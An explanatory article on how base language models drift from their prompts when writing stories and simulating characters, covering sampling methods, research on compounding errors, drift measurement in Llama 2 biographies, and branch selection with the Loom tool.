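# Keeping base language models on topic when they simulate characters and stories

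## What base models are and what drift means

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict the next piece of existing text. OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 are well-known examples. A base model writes the second page of a story when given the first, or the next answer in a half-finished interview, in something like the speaker's voice. Chatbots such as ChatGPT start from the same kind of network, but their developers train it further to answer requests, usually as an assistant. The result is called an instruction-tuned model.

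Some writers and researchers still prefer base models for fiction and for simulating people, because a base model can write in almost any voice. But over several pages, stories tend to wander from their openings and characters to lose the traits the prompt gave them. "Drift" is the usual word for this, though authors use it for different faults.

### One token at a time

A base model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The context is all the text available to the model when it predicts the next token, including text it has already generated. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a base model as a conditional probability distribution, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$, where $w_1 \ldots w_n$ is the context and $w_{n+1}$ is the next token. The model computes a probability for every token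 in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token, either in proportion to these probabilities or by a rule that favours likelier tokens more strongly, appends it to the context and runs the model again.

Suppose the context is this opening:

> Inspector Marsh hated gadgets and never wasted a word. In the winter of 1931 she stood over a body in Professor Hale's study in London. The lamp on the desk was still warm.

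One run might continue with "Somebody had sat here within the hour." Another might continue with "It was a handsome lamp, brass, with a green glass shade." Both sentences are typical of what follows such an opening in published fiction. But the two runs now have different contexts, so the probabilities of everything that could follow also differ. The first sentence makes a search of the room more likely, while the second makes more description of the lamp likely and very slightly raises the chance of text that belongs in a shop catalogue.

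The chain rule of probability gives the probability of a whole text of $T$ tokens as a product:

$$P(w_1 \ldots w_T) = P(w_1) \times P(w_2 \mid w_1) \times \cdots \times P(w_T \mid w_1 \ldots w_{T-1})$$

The formula for a continuation includes only the factors for tokens after the prompt. Each factor depends on all the earlier tokens in the context, and the formula does not distinguish tokens a person wrote from tokens the model wrote. If the model writes a stray sentence, that sentence therefore becomes evidence about what kind of text this is, just as the opening is. This effect of a model's earlier output on what it writes next is called self-conditioning.

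Small chances of straying also add up. Suppose each sentence has a 1 in 100 chance of leaving the detective story. The chance that 100 sentences all stay inside it is then 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. A run that strays could come back, but its context now contains the digression. The context also has a maximum length, so in a long enough text the model can no longer read the opening.

Older text generators planned their content before putting it into words. In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) partly attribute drift to the loss of that step, because models that write token by token keep each sentence consistent with its neighbours but are much weaker at holding a larger structure together.

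### Simulators and predictors

A base model is trained on text that includes novels, screenplays, interviews and news articles by many authors, and the context determines whose voice it writes in. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed calling such a model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern every animal without sharing any animal's aims. In the same way, a model can produce Inspector Marsh and her murderer without being either of them.

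Shanahan and colleagues made this picture more exact with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game thinks of an object and keeps to it. A dialogue agent built on a language model doesn't settle on an object when a user asks it to think of one. It generates answers consistent with its earlier ones, and each answer narrows the set of objects that would still fit. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. On this account, characters work the same way. The model keeps a distribution over all the characters who fit the text so far, and every new sentence narrows it. The base model has no authentic voice of its own behind these characters. Shanahan and colleagues note in a footnote that the agent could easily avoid the problem in the game by writing the object down, either hidden from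 the player or in code. Similarly, whether Marsh is married is open until a sentence in the context settles it.

Critics answer that "predictor" covers all this with fewer assumptions. The forum post *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* makes this case most fully. Its first objection is that "a simulation" suggests one particular world with one person in it, whereas a prediction spreads probability over every source that could have produced the text. The post's example is the beginning of a news item in which John McCain has been seen tending bar at a seedy nightclub. From a few quick samples, the post estimates that code-davinci-002, a base model from OpenAI, assigned about 90% probability to the item coming from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. The model presumably could not identify the *Onion* writer or the date, and it did not need either to predict the text.

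The second complaint, that a model can predict very well and still generate badly, bears more directly on drift. Suppose we add to a good model's vocabulary a token that never occurs in the training text, give it a 1% probability at every step, and make it repeat for ever once it has appeared. The model's prediction error on existing text rises by only about 0.01 per token, measured in natural logarithms. Yet a 1,000-token text written by this model will contain the added token with a probability of 0.99996, and everything after it will be rubbish. Training on existing text never exposes the model to its own mistakes, so a low error on that text is weak evidence of how the model will continue after making one. Real models have no such token. The post's author suggests, but is unsure, that loops of repetition are the everyday counterpart.

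A related post, *You’re not a simulation, ’cause you’re hallucinating*, gives a case where the two words lead to different expectations. A user asks a model for a review of an invented film, written by a character famous for honesty. A faithful simulation of that character would admit to never having heard of the film. The model writes the review anyway, as we would expect if it is predicting the text that follows a review's heading.

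Defenders of the simulator view concede most of this. One person who replied to *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* had always taken "simulation" to mean a distribution over possible worlds, and another, who preferred the word "predictor", called the disagreement mostly terminological. A third wanted to keep the distinction between the model and its characters. This commenter argued that people who speak only of prediction can end up asking whether the model is an agent that wants to predict well, and that the word "simulator" prevents that mistake. That is a fair defense of the word, but it does not show that using it leads to better forecasts. The critics' vocabulary is more useful for explaining drift, because a base model continues a document, and a character lasts only as long as the document remains the kind that would contain that character.

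### Five things that can happen to a detective story

Here is an invented continuation of the Marsh opening. Each letter marks the place where something different begins.

> Somebody had sat here within the hour. Marsh turned the body over. (a) It was Hale's brother, who had telephoned her that morning to report Hale dead. In his coat she found a railway ticket to Edinburgh, (b) the largest port on the south coast of England. "He meant to run," she said. (c) "He meant to run." She looked at the lamp. He meant to run. (d) And what a lovely thing it was, she told the constable, she had always adored a clever lamp, she could talk about switches all night, and this one had the smoothest dimmer she had ever tried. (e) It arrived in two days and took five minutes to set up. The cord is a little short for a large desk, but for the price you will not find better. Four stars.

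The plot turns at (a). The turn surprises the reader but contradicts nothing in the opening, and the next sentences build on it by establishing that the dead man had a ticket and a reason to leave. We would call such a turn deliberate in a human author, but a base model has no plan to consult, so we must judge the turn from the text, by whether the earlier facts still hold and whether the story uses the new one. A measure that penalises any distance from the opening would penalise good twists as well as lapses.

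The clause at (b) is a factual error, because Edinburgh is in Scotland. The story could continue for pages without any character noticing. Factual errors are harder to identify in fiction, since a liar or a fool may say false things in character, but here the narrator makes the claim and nothing in the story calls for it.

Repetition starts at (c). A detective may well say something twice, but by the third time the text has begun to loop. Each copy in the context makes another copy more likely.

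At (d) the text is still a detective story, with a study, a constable and a lamp, but Marsh no longer matches the opening, where she was terse and hated gadgets. This is persona drift, in which a simulated character loses its assigned traits as the text or conversation grows. Shanahan and colleagues describe how this happens in dialogue. The prompt can hold only a brief description of a character, and newer text extends or overwrites that description as the conversation goes on. When a character in a novel changes for reasons the novel supplies, readers call it character development.

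Semantic drift is the movement of generated text away from the topic, facts or story that the prompt set up. It clearly begins at (e), where Marsh, the body and the year 1931 have all disappeared. The review is good on its own, so a check that reads one sentence at a time would pass it. The boundary between (d) and (e) is not sharp, because the praise of the dimmer makes a product review the likely continuation. Persona drift led to semantic drift here, but the reverse can also happen.

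Published work does not always make these distinctions. Spataru and colleagues noticed that authors used "semantic drift" in different ways, and proposed a definition broad enough to cover most of them. In their definition, text drifts when it departs from the subject set by the prompt and becomes steadily less relevant, coherent or truthful. They count repetition loops and invented facts as types of drift, so (b), (c) and (e) could all fall under the term. The narrower sense is more useful for choosing a remedy, because a penalty on repeated words may stop (c) but won't help with Marsh's character.

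Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, used finer categories. They paid crowd workers to mark faults in about 1,300 paragraphs of English news text, each continuing a one-sentence prompt. People wrote some of the paragraphs, and the rest came from GPT-3, two sizes of GPT-2, and Grover, a model with the same design as the larger GPT-2 but trained on news. All four models only continued text. The workers' labels included "off-prompt" for text that is unrelated to the prompt or contradicts it, "redundant", "self-contradiction", "incoherent" and several kinds of factual error. By those labels, the ticket to Edinburgh is a factual error, the loop is redundant, and both Marsh's new love of lamps and the review are off-prompt, so that one label covers both persona drift and semantic drift.

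One of their real examples resembles the invented one. The prompt said that the long-rumoured Apple car might finally become a reality. In one paragraph, GPT-3 went from a plausible report about contract manufacturers to CarPlay, Apple's software for car dashboards, and finally to a line about a 2015 conference and a joke about Mondays, which the annotation marks as a change of subject. Larger models made fewer errors of general knowledge and common sense and wrote fewer incoherent passages, but improvement on off-prompt errors levelled off between the larger GPT-2 and GPT-3. Dou and colleagues kept to paragraphs of 80 to 145 tokens and left longer narratives to later work, so their counts cannot measure how drift builds up over pages. They also point out that two continuations with almost nothing in common can both be valid answers to the same prompt, which is why counting drift in fiction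 still takes human judgment.

### What instruction tuning changes

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put the idea of many characters into a formula. Let $c$ be the dialogue so far, $u$ the next utterance, and $z$ the hidden state of whoever is speaking, including beliefs, mood and goals. Then

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz$$

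The formula amounts to choosing a speaker who fits the dialogue so far, then choosing something that speaker would say. A short context fits many speakers, so $p(z \mid c)$ is broad and the output varies. The formula describes human text, and a base model approximates it to the extent that its training succeeded and its training text was representative. The formula also explains why Marsh may be a widow in one run of the same opening and a newlywed in another. Kang and colleagues do not count this as a mistake by the model, since the opening describes a whole population of inspectors and each run picks out a different part of it. Once a run gives her a new trait, that trait constrains later text only if it stays in the context.

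Instruction tuning narrows the choice of speaker. Developers want the same request to bring a similar reply in a consistent voice, so the personality part of $z$ depends very little on $c$. Tuning also makes the model quick to treat any text in its context as an instruction. In one test, a human, a base model and an instruction-tuned model each played a traveller with a private list of preferences. When asked how they were, the human and the base model said they were fine. The instruction-tuned model responded by asking for places with Covid precautions and outdoor seating, one of the preferences on its list.

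That is a serious loss for a novelist, or for a researcher who needs to simulate many believable people. Real people are often vague, stubborn, rude and off the subject, and Kang and colleagues found that base models produced more varied dialogue that was closer to human dialogue in most of their comparisons. Shanahan and colleagues say that the training that makes a commercial assistant safer can also make it less creative, though they warn that a dialogue agent without it is liable to produce toxic text. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a base model sometimes produces dialogue from the wrong domain altogether, as in the Marsh story, and may lose track of a speaker's intentions over a long context. Switching to an instruction-tuned model does not entirely solve the problem, because they list persona drift among the known faults of those models too when they play human users. Someone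 who wants distinct voices for Marsh, the murderer and the constable may reasonably choose the base model and do the work of keeping the story on topic.

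## Sampling errors in GPT-2 stories and Llama 2 biographies

Software can use several rules to choose tokens from a base model's probabilities. Greedy decoding, the simplest, always takes the most likely next token. Beam search extends several candidate continuations in parallel and returns one with a high total probability. Both work fairly well in translation, where the source sentence determines most of what the output can contain, but they fail in stories and other open-ended text.

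Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, measured how often GPT-2 Large, a base model with 762 million parameters, got stuck repeating itself. The model continued the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens, producing 5,000 passages with each decoding method. With greedy decoding, about 74% of the passages ended in a loop, meaning the same phrase appeared at least three times in a row. The rate was 29% with beam search and 0.3% in the human-written originals. In one example, the prompt described a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and the model, using beam search, repeated the full name of a Mexican university over and over.

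Part of the cause is self-conditioning. For the vast majority of phrases that Holtzman and colleagues tried, including randomly chosen ones, GPT-2's probability for the phrase rose each time it was repeated. Once a loop begins, the most likely next token is usually the next token of the loop, so a rule that always picks the most likely token stays in the loop. The other part is that people do not write the most likely text. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step, was 12.4 for the human passages and 1.5 for beam search. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that this is a lasting property of language, since speakers avoid stating the obvious, and they doubted that larger models trained in the same way would fix it.

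Pure sampling, which draws each token in proportion to its probability, almost never produced loops, but its passages had a perplexity of 22.7, nearly twice that of human text. The unicorns became cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros", and a professor rambled to Sky News about being interviewed by television reporters. Holtzman and colleagues blamed the tail of the distribution, the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a very small probability. The model gives these tokens too much probability in total, so sampling picks one fairly often.

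If unsuitable tokens hold 5% of the probability at every step, the chance of avoiding them for 100 tokens, only about a paragraph, is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. Experiments on compounding error suggest that the effects of a slip are less severe than this calculation implies, but it shows why most people who generate text reshape the low-probability tail or cut it off.

### Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling

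Temperature reshapes the whole distribution. The network first computes a score $u_i$ for each token $i$, and the temperature $t$ divides the scores before they become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/t)}$$

At $t = 1$ the model's own probabilities stand. Lower values favour the likeliest tokens, and higher values flatten the distribution.

Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Holtzman and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling, which many programs call top-p. It keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

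After the words "The lamp on the desk was still" in the Inspector Marsh story, the model might give "warm" a probability of 50%, "lit" 25% and "burning" 15%, with the last 10% spread evenly over 1,000 other tokens. The rules then change these probabilities as follows.

| Rule | warm | lit | burning | the other 1,000 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling ($t = 1$) | 50% | 25% | 15% | 10% |
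| Temperature 0.5 | 74.6% | 18.7% | 6.7% | 0.003% |
| Temperature 2 | 6.1% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 86.2% |
| Top-k, $k = 2$ | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus, $p = 0.9$ | 55.6% | 27.8% | 16.7% | 0 |

In top-k sampling, no single $k$ suits every position. With $k = 40$, the sampler would keep 37 tokens from the tail in the lamp sentence, and rescaling would make each of them likelier than before. After "She opened the door and saw a", hundreds of nouns would fit, and the same $k$ would exclude most of them. Nucleus sampling instead keeps more or fewer tokens depending on the distribution.

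In Holtzman and colleagues' tests, nucleus sampling at $p = 0.95$ looped in 0.36% of passages and came close to human perplexity. It also scored highest, 0.97, on a measure that combines human ratings of how typical a text is with the model's own probabilities. Top-k with $k = 640$ scored 0.94, pure sampling 0.67, and the then common $k = 40$ only 0.19. The score would have been nearly zero for any method that gives some tokens zero probability, so Holtzman and colleagues mixed in a little of the full distribution before scoring top-k and nucleus text. Nucleus sampling did not keep every text on topic. Its version of a news report about stranded whales switched to birds.

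Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, later gave a theoretical reason why cutting the tail works. They proved that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a nonzero true probability, meaning it could come next in human text. This guarantee is weak for fiction because a possible continuation can still take the story off topic. For example, a sentence about delivery times could follow the description of a lamp, but it would end the detective story.

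### Story endings at larger values of k

Wang, Li and Zheng (2021), in *Sentence Semantic Regression for Text Generation*, looked for drift directly by varying $k$. They trained the smallest GPT-2 further on about 88,000 five-sentence stories about everyday events, but did not train it to follow instructions. They then gave it the first four sentences of other stories and had it write the fifth. As $k$ grew, the endings became more varied and shared far fewer word sequences with the human endings. Wang and colleagues concluded that a larger $k$ makes topic drift worse.

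In one story, Willie buys a shed for his belongings, has trouble putting it up and calls friends for help. In one of the fine-tuned GPT-2's four endings, Willie sells the shed and makes enough money to pay for the house, and in another "they" buy the shed a few days later. Wang and colleagues' own system first predicted a numerical summary of the next sentence's meaning, then generated the words from that summary and the earlier sentences. Its endings were all about friends working on the shed, and its overlap with the human endings stayed fairly stable as $k$ grew. In 100 comparisons, human judges found its ending more logical 27 times and less logical 16 times, and called the rest ties.

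The trend is plausible, but overlap with one human ending is a poor measure of drift, because a good ending that differs from the human one also has low overlap. GPT-2's fourth ending for Willie, in which the shed becomes a nice storage place, is sensible. The rival system wrote "They helped pile the shed down", which is on topic but makes no sense. The experiment also stops after one sentence, so it cannot show whether an odd ending would have led to an odder sixth sentence.

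### Min-p and the dispute over its evidence

Min-p, a newer rule, keeps a token only if its probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposed it as a way to get varied text at high temperatures without losing coherence. In the lamp sentence at temperature 2, the tail holds 86% of the probability, so a nucleus of 0.9 would have to include nearly 900 of the thousand stray tokens. But each stray token has a probability of only 0.09%, compared with 6.1% for "warm", the most likely token. With the fraction set at 0.1, min-p removes every token below 0.61%, including all the stray ones.

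The min-p paper earned an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and common software libraries now include the rule. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined its evidence. The human study had compared min-p with top-p and pure sampling, but the first versions of the min-p paper left out the pure-sampling scores, a third of the data. Schaeffer and colleagues tested min-p against both methods for quality and diversity at three temperatures, a total of 12 comparisons. Min-p was significantly better in five. After they corrected for the number of tests, it was significantly better only in quality against pure sampling at temperature 3.

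Nguyen and colleagues responded with a second human study, which used a complete story instead of three short paragraphs. Min-p did score higher than the other rules in some settings, but Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that these were high-temperature settings, where min-p scored lower than it did at temperature 1. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested nine models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, on a set of school mathematics problems. When each rule got the same amount of tuning, min-p generally did no better than the others, though it did better for a couple of models when they changed the prompt format. Nguyen and colleagues withdrew a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, because the search behind it had returned many false matches.

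The critique's mathematics results are weak evidence about fiction because mathematics problems have one right answer. The human ratings are more relevant, and they give a writer no strong reason to prefer min-p at ordinary temperatures. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the data weakly suggest a benefit at very high temperatures, but text sampled at those temperatures is worse under every rule. They also accept that new evidence could change their conclusion. Someone with a base model is probably better off tuning whichever rule their software offers than searching for the best one.

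### Whether errors compound

All these rules aim to prevent a bad token. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether one bad token leads to more. Models train on human text but continue their own text when generating, a mismatch usually called "exposure bias". The fear is that each mistake makes the context stranger and the next mistake more likely.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, gave the fear a precise form. Let $\epsilon$ be the model's average error per token when it reads human text, and let $T$ be the number of tokens it generates. Then its total error $R$ lies between two bounds:

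$$T\epsilon \le R \le T^2\epsilon$$

Doubling a text's length doubles the total error at the lower bound, where errors don't compound, and quadruples it at the upper bound, where every error makes all later steps worse.

Measuring $R$ requires the right probabilities at every step, which nobody knows. Arora and colleagues instead used the probabilities of a GPT-2 further trained on Wikipedia articles, and counted the distance between these and the probabilities of the smallest ordinary GPT-2 as error. Over 20,000 prompts, with texts of up to 512 tokens, the accumulated error grew almost as fast as the square of the length. It exceeded the lower bound by 70% with beam search, 61% with greedy decoding, 49% with nucleus sampling, 39% with pure sampling, and 25% with sampling at temperature 1.2. Perplexity on human text, the standard measure of a model's quality, tracked the error per step almost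 perfectly but the accumulated error only loosely.

Those percentages are less alarming than the shape of the curve. An excess of 39% means 1.39 times the error of a model whose mistakes never compound, while the upper bound for a text of several hundred tokens is several hundred times that error. The sampling rules also rank in the same order by excess error as by repetition, so loops may account for a good part of the effect. The stand-in is also a weak evaluator, because it is itself a GPT-2 and was trained on no more of the odd contexts than the model it evaluates.

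He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (later retitled *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*). They reasoned that if a model's own text makes its continuation worse, replacing that text with human writing should make the continuation much better, and more so the longer the passage replaced. They trained two small models on Wikipedia articles, one a transformer, like GPT-2, and the other of an older design. Each model continued either human passages or its own. Human passages improved the scores by about 1%, and the gain did not grow as the passages lengthened from 20 to 60 tokens, or in further trials with 80 and 100. Human raters scored the quality of the transformer's continuations from 0 to 5, giving 3.61 after 60 tokens of human text and 3.59 after 60 tokens of the model's own.

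He and colleagues then deliberately damaged the context. Replacing 30% of the words in a human passage with random ones lowered the quality of the model's continuation by about 10%, so a bad enough context does hurt. But when they shuffled a passage's words, the damage faded as the model wrote more, which they call self-recovery. For example, after a shuffled passage from an article about Frank Headlam, an air force officer, the model immediately wrote a readable account of the wing commander who replaced him.

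This self-recovery is weak evidence that a story will keep to its premise. Continuing from its own text, the same model wrote that Headlam flew Japanese fighters in large numbers after the war, in sentences no worse than before. The raters were told to ignore the context when they scored quality. When they scored consistency, they compared the new text with a context that included whatever the model had already written. A text that drifts gradually from its subject could therefore score well at every step. He et al. concede that their measures are only proxies, and that a model that ignored its context entirely would pass.

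The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. He and colleagues tested short passages to see whether the next 20 tokens were any worse, while Arora and colleagues added up error over hundreds of tokens, including text generated with the decoding rules most prone to loops. Both studies used small models without instruction tuning, and neither measured whether the text stayed on topic. Together, they suggest that models usually recover grammar and local sense after a slip but often fail to escape loops.

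This also shows a flaw in the calculation that gave 0.6%, which assumes the same 5% risk at every token, whatever came before. Real risks vary with position and come in clusters. In a loop, the risk rises after a slip, while after an odd adjective it may soon return to its earlier level. If one passage in ten were half unsuitable words and the other nine had none, the average would still be 5% per token, but 90% of passages would have no slips. The calculation also gives only the chance of no slip at all. That equals the chance of a usable paragraph only if a single unsuitable word ruins everything after it, which He and colleagues' results with shuffled passages contradict.

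### Measuring drift in Llama 2 biographies

Spataru and colleagues looked more directly at where errors fall in a finished text. They tested Meta's Llama 2 base models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the instruction-tuned 70B-Chat. The base models continued the start of a Wikipedia article about a named person, and the chat model answered a request for a biography. Each model covered 500 people.

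Spataru and colleagues checked the biographies with an adapted version of FActScore, an existing fact-checking procedure. Llama 2 70B-Chat split each biography into single statements, and the procedure marked each one as supported or unsupported by Wikipedia. On 180 paragraphs that people had also split by hand, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.94. A true statement counts as unsupported if it is off the subject, as the statement that Mariah Carey is a singer would be in a biography of the rapper Iggy Azalea.

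The drift score measures how cleanly a text divides into a supported beginning and an unsupported end. Number the facts from 1 to $N$, and let $s_i$ be 1 if fact $i$ is supported and 0 if it is not. Then

$$SD = \max_k \; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i + \frac{1}{N-k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{N} (1 - s_i)\right)$$

For each possible split after fact $k$, the formula averages the share of supported facts before the split and the share of unsupported facts after it. The highest average is the score, and the split that produces it is the drift point. Suppose a biography contains eight facts, and the checker marks the first, second, fourth and fifth as supported and the rest as unsupported.

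| Split after fact | Supported before | Unsupported after | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 1 | 4 of 7 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 6 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 1 | 0.79 |

The drift point comes after the fifth fact, and the score is 0.90. Because the formula uses the highest-scoring split, it can inflate a short text's score. Eight facts that alternate between right and wrong score 0.79 when split after the first. Spataru and colleagues therefore also tried requiring a minimum number of facts on each side of the split. With a minimum of three, the alternating text scores 0.63 and the example still scores 0.90.

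Llama 2 70B averaged 0.78 over its biographies, which contained about 44 facts each. The smaller base models scored 0.76 and 0.77, and the chat model 0.77. Size improved accuracy, from 35% of facts supported in the 7B model to 45% in the 70B, but hardly changed the tendency to put the correct facts first. Shuffling the facts in the high-scoring paragraphs rarely gave a score as high as the original. The paper gives the chance as below 0.02 in one place and below 0.02% in another, but even the larger figure makes it unlikely that those paragraphs scored high by accident. Drift often began early, with the drift point falling within the first tenth of the facts in 37% of the 70B model's biographies.

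The order of the facts alone does not show that early errors caused the later ones. A biography usually opens with a person's occupation, which is easy to guess, and goes on to schools, dates and relatives, which are much harder. A model could therefore produce the same pattern even if its errors never influenced each other. Spataru and colleagues describe biographies that begin with a few correct, generic facts and are made up after that.

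### Stopping, reranking and outside tools

If the errors come late, a shorter text will be more accurate. Spataru and colleagues tried several ways of using this on the base model Llama 2 70B.

| Method | Facts per biography | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 44 | 45% |
| Cut at the true drift point | 10 | 82% |
| Stop when the end-of-text token is among the five likeliest | 14 | 58% |
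| Stop when agreement between samples falls | 13 | 68% |
| Rerank each sentence | 40 | 53% |
| Rerank, and stop when agreement falls | 17 | 67% |
| One question to an outside tool | 42 | 44% |
| Unlimited questions | 19 | 54% |

Cutting at the true drift point requires knowing which facts are wrong, so it serves only as a benchmark. The agreement method can be used in practice. The model writes three more biographies of the same person, and software compares each sentence of the original with the closest sentence in each of the others. A sentence that resembles nothing in the other three is probably an invention. Generation stops when the mismatch rises a set proportion, here 50%, above that of the first sentence. This setting also discarded more than half of the correct facts. The model's own token probabilities would have taken less computation to use, but they had little relation to whether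 a sentence was accurate.

Reranking preserves the length of the text. The model writes five versions of each sentence, and the software picks the one that agrees best with the other samples and has not already appeared. This raised accuracy by about nine percentage points and removed few facts, but Spataru and colleagues roughly estimate that it took about 40 times the computation. On 5,000 Wikipedia articles of all kinds, reranking again improved every measure of accuracy they used, while stopping at the end-of-text token raised some and lowered others.

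The outside tool, a separate system called Atlas that looks up answers, did worst. An example in the prompt showed the model how to query it. Allowing one query per biography changed nothing. With unlimited queries, 54 of the 500 biographies contained no facts at all, and the rest were about ten points less accurate than biographies of similar length from the stopping method. The model made unnecessary queries and handled Atlas's wrong answers poorly. After finishing some biographies, it also went on to write about how to make API calls (requests from one program to another), because the tool's instructions had become part of the document that the base model was continuing.

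### From biographies to fiction

Some of this applies to stories too. A reader could mark whether each statement in the Marsh story fits what the story has already established, then use the same formula to find the point after which most statements no longer fit. The rule against true but irrelevant facts would also catch the four-star lamp review, even if every word about the lamp were accurate.

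But Wikipedia can't be used to check whether Professor Hale had a brother. A story establishes its own facts and may later overturn them on purpose, so a checker that compares each statement with the earlier ones would mark a good twist as an error. Counting facts also misses most persona drift. Marsh could report every clue correctly while chattering about switches, and the score would not change.

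The remedies carry over to fiction less well than the measure does. Stopping early is sensible for medical advice, where saying nothing is better than saying something false, but a novelist needs the story to continue. Reranking by agreement favours the sentence that most resembles what the model would write anyway. That sentence is more likely to be true in a biography, but more likely to be dull in a detective story. Reranking would probably reject the twist in which the dead man turns out to be Hale's brother. Spataru and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for variety and that it may matter for stories. They suggest replacing their measure of agreement with one that allows for style, but did not test one on fiction. Some writers who use base models read several continuations and choose one themselves.

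## Selecting among branches with Loom

Loom is a program that stores a base model's continuations in a tree and lets a person choose which branches to continue. Janus built it after experimenting with GPT-3 in AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game, starting in the summer of 2020. Janus recalls in an appendix to *Cyborgism*, a 2023 forum post written with Nicholas Kees, that simulated scenes from history soon slid into surrealism, science fiction and psychological horror. The historical figures stayed recognisable partly because janus cut short, edited or regenerated any passage that damaged them. But each new attempt took 15 seconds, and the game could not keep two versions of a story. Janus first wrote a web page that displayed up to a dozen continuations side by side, and then wrote Loom.

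### How a session works

Suppose a writer starts a tree with the Inspector Marsh opening, which ends with the warm lamp, and asks for four short continuations. Loom attaches them to the opening as four branches:

1. Somebody had sat here within the hour.
2. It was a handsome lamp, brass, with a green glass shade.
3. Marsh switched it off and listened to the house.
4. The lamp on the desk was still warm.

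The writer reads all four. She prunes the fourth, which has started to loop, and ignores the second, because a description of the lamp could lead anywhere. She selects the first and generates four continuations of it. The model's context contains only the path from the opening to the selected branch, so the rejected sentences don't affect what comes next. A few steps later, every continuation has Marsh chatting about switches. The writer goes back up the tree to the third branch and continues from there, with none of the chatter in the context.

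In *loom*, the notes published with the program's code, the developer socketteer lists tools for this work, such as bookmarks, chapters, a marker for visited branches, and a hidden memory that the user can change at each point in the tree. Other programmers have copied the design. With *Loom plugin for Obsidian*, an add-on for a note-taking program, the user presses two keys anywhere in a text to get a set number of continuations from that point.

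Reynolds and McDonell (2021) describe an early version of Loom in *Multiversal views on language models*. They point out that branches can differ about the present as well as the future, so choosing one may settle both whether Marsh is married and what she does next.

*First Cloth* (2026) records a small tree made with coloom, a new tool of this type. A person typed "The two of them sat at the loom, human and machine," and gpt-4-base, the base version of GPT-4, continued it twice. The most likely next token was "working", with a probability of 15%. The five most likely tokens had a combined probability of 36%, so a sampler would usually draw a different one. One branch began with "working" and became a romance between a woman named Becky and a machine. The other began with "as", which had a probability of 2%, and was about a boy who helps a loom grow into a computer while an old woman becomes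 increasingly distant. This second branch stopped mid-sentence at the length limit, and nobody continued it.

Branching is useful at a point like that, where many tokens are plausible. At other points the model gives one token a probability above 99%, so a second branch would probably start with a mistake. Reynolds and McDonell therefore set the number of branches by drawing different tokens until their combined probability passed a threshold, much as nucleus sampling sets the number of tokens it keeps.

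### An essay made by selection

Janus later published a long essay made with the base model code-davinci-002. Janus typed one heading, about natural language as executable code, and the symbol that begins a quotation, and the model wrote nearly all the rest. Janus chose among the branches in Loom and made occasional small edits to steer the text toward certain ideas about language models that janus had not seen in print.

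The first half of the essay stays on the topic of its heading. It compares a sentence to a program and a reader to the computer that runs it, then describes an imaginary machine called Echo that learns the laws of language from a large stock of text. The later parts are looser, with warning boxes, unfinished to-do notes, and unnamed speakers who argue in brackets. A character called the analyst claims to have edited the text, and the essay ends with a new version of the Tower of Babel. The subject is still language and machines, but the academic essay has turned into something like a notebook and then a myth, and the author's voice has changed too.

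That is at least persona drift by the definitions used so far. Janus replies that keeping every passage was deliberate. Both can be true, because people selecting branches remove only what they dislike, and janus likes strangeness. Selection did not make the essay accurate either. Most of its links don't work, and several readers recognised that the quotations were invented.

Some readers told janus the essay was among the most profound things they had ever read. One critic called it fog and argued that pruning can only find what is already in the material. Another reader thought a human had supplied most of the art, and janus agreed that the ideas were largely janus's own, although the model had written nearly all the words. The essay shows that one person can keep a base model on a theme for many pages. Nobody published the model's unselected attempts at the same heading, so we cannot tell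 how much the selection contributed to this.

### How many branches, how long and how random

Janus usually generates fewer than five continuations at each point, but sometimes more than a hundred, and usually branches again within a paragraph. A group using code-davinci-002 at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, in early 2023 settled on five to ten continuations near the start of a tree and fewer than three a few levels down. When a promising branch became dull, they raised the temperature or generated more continuations.

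They found that temperatures from 0.5 to just above 1.0 worked best. Lower settings seemed to produce more repetition, and above 1.5 the text was gibberish for most purposes. They recommended no fixed length for continuations. Long ones sometimes develop a story more interestingly, but they take longer to read and are more likely to lose their formatting, especially in dialogue. Short ones cost more when a company charges for each request, because the model has to reprocess all the preceding text each time.

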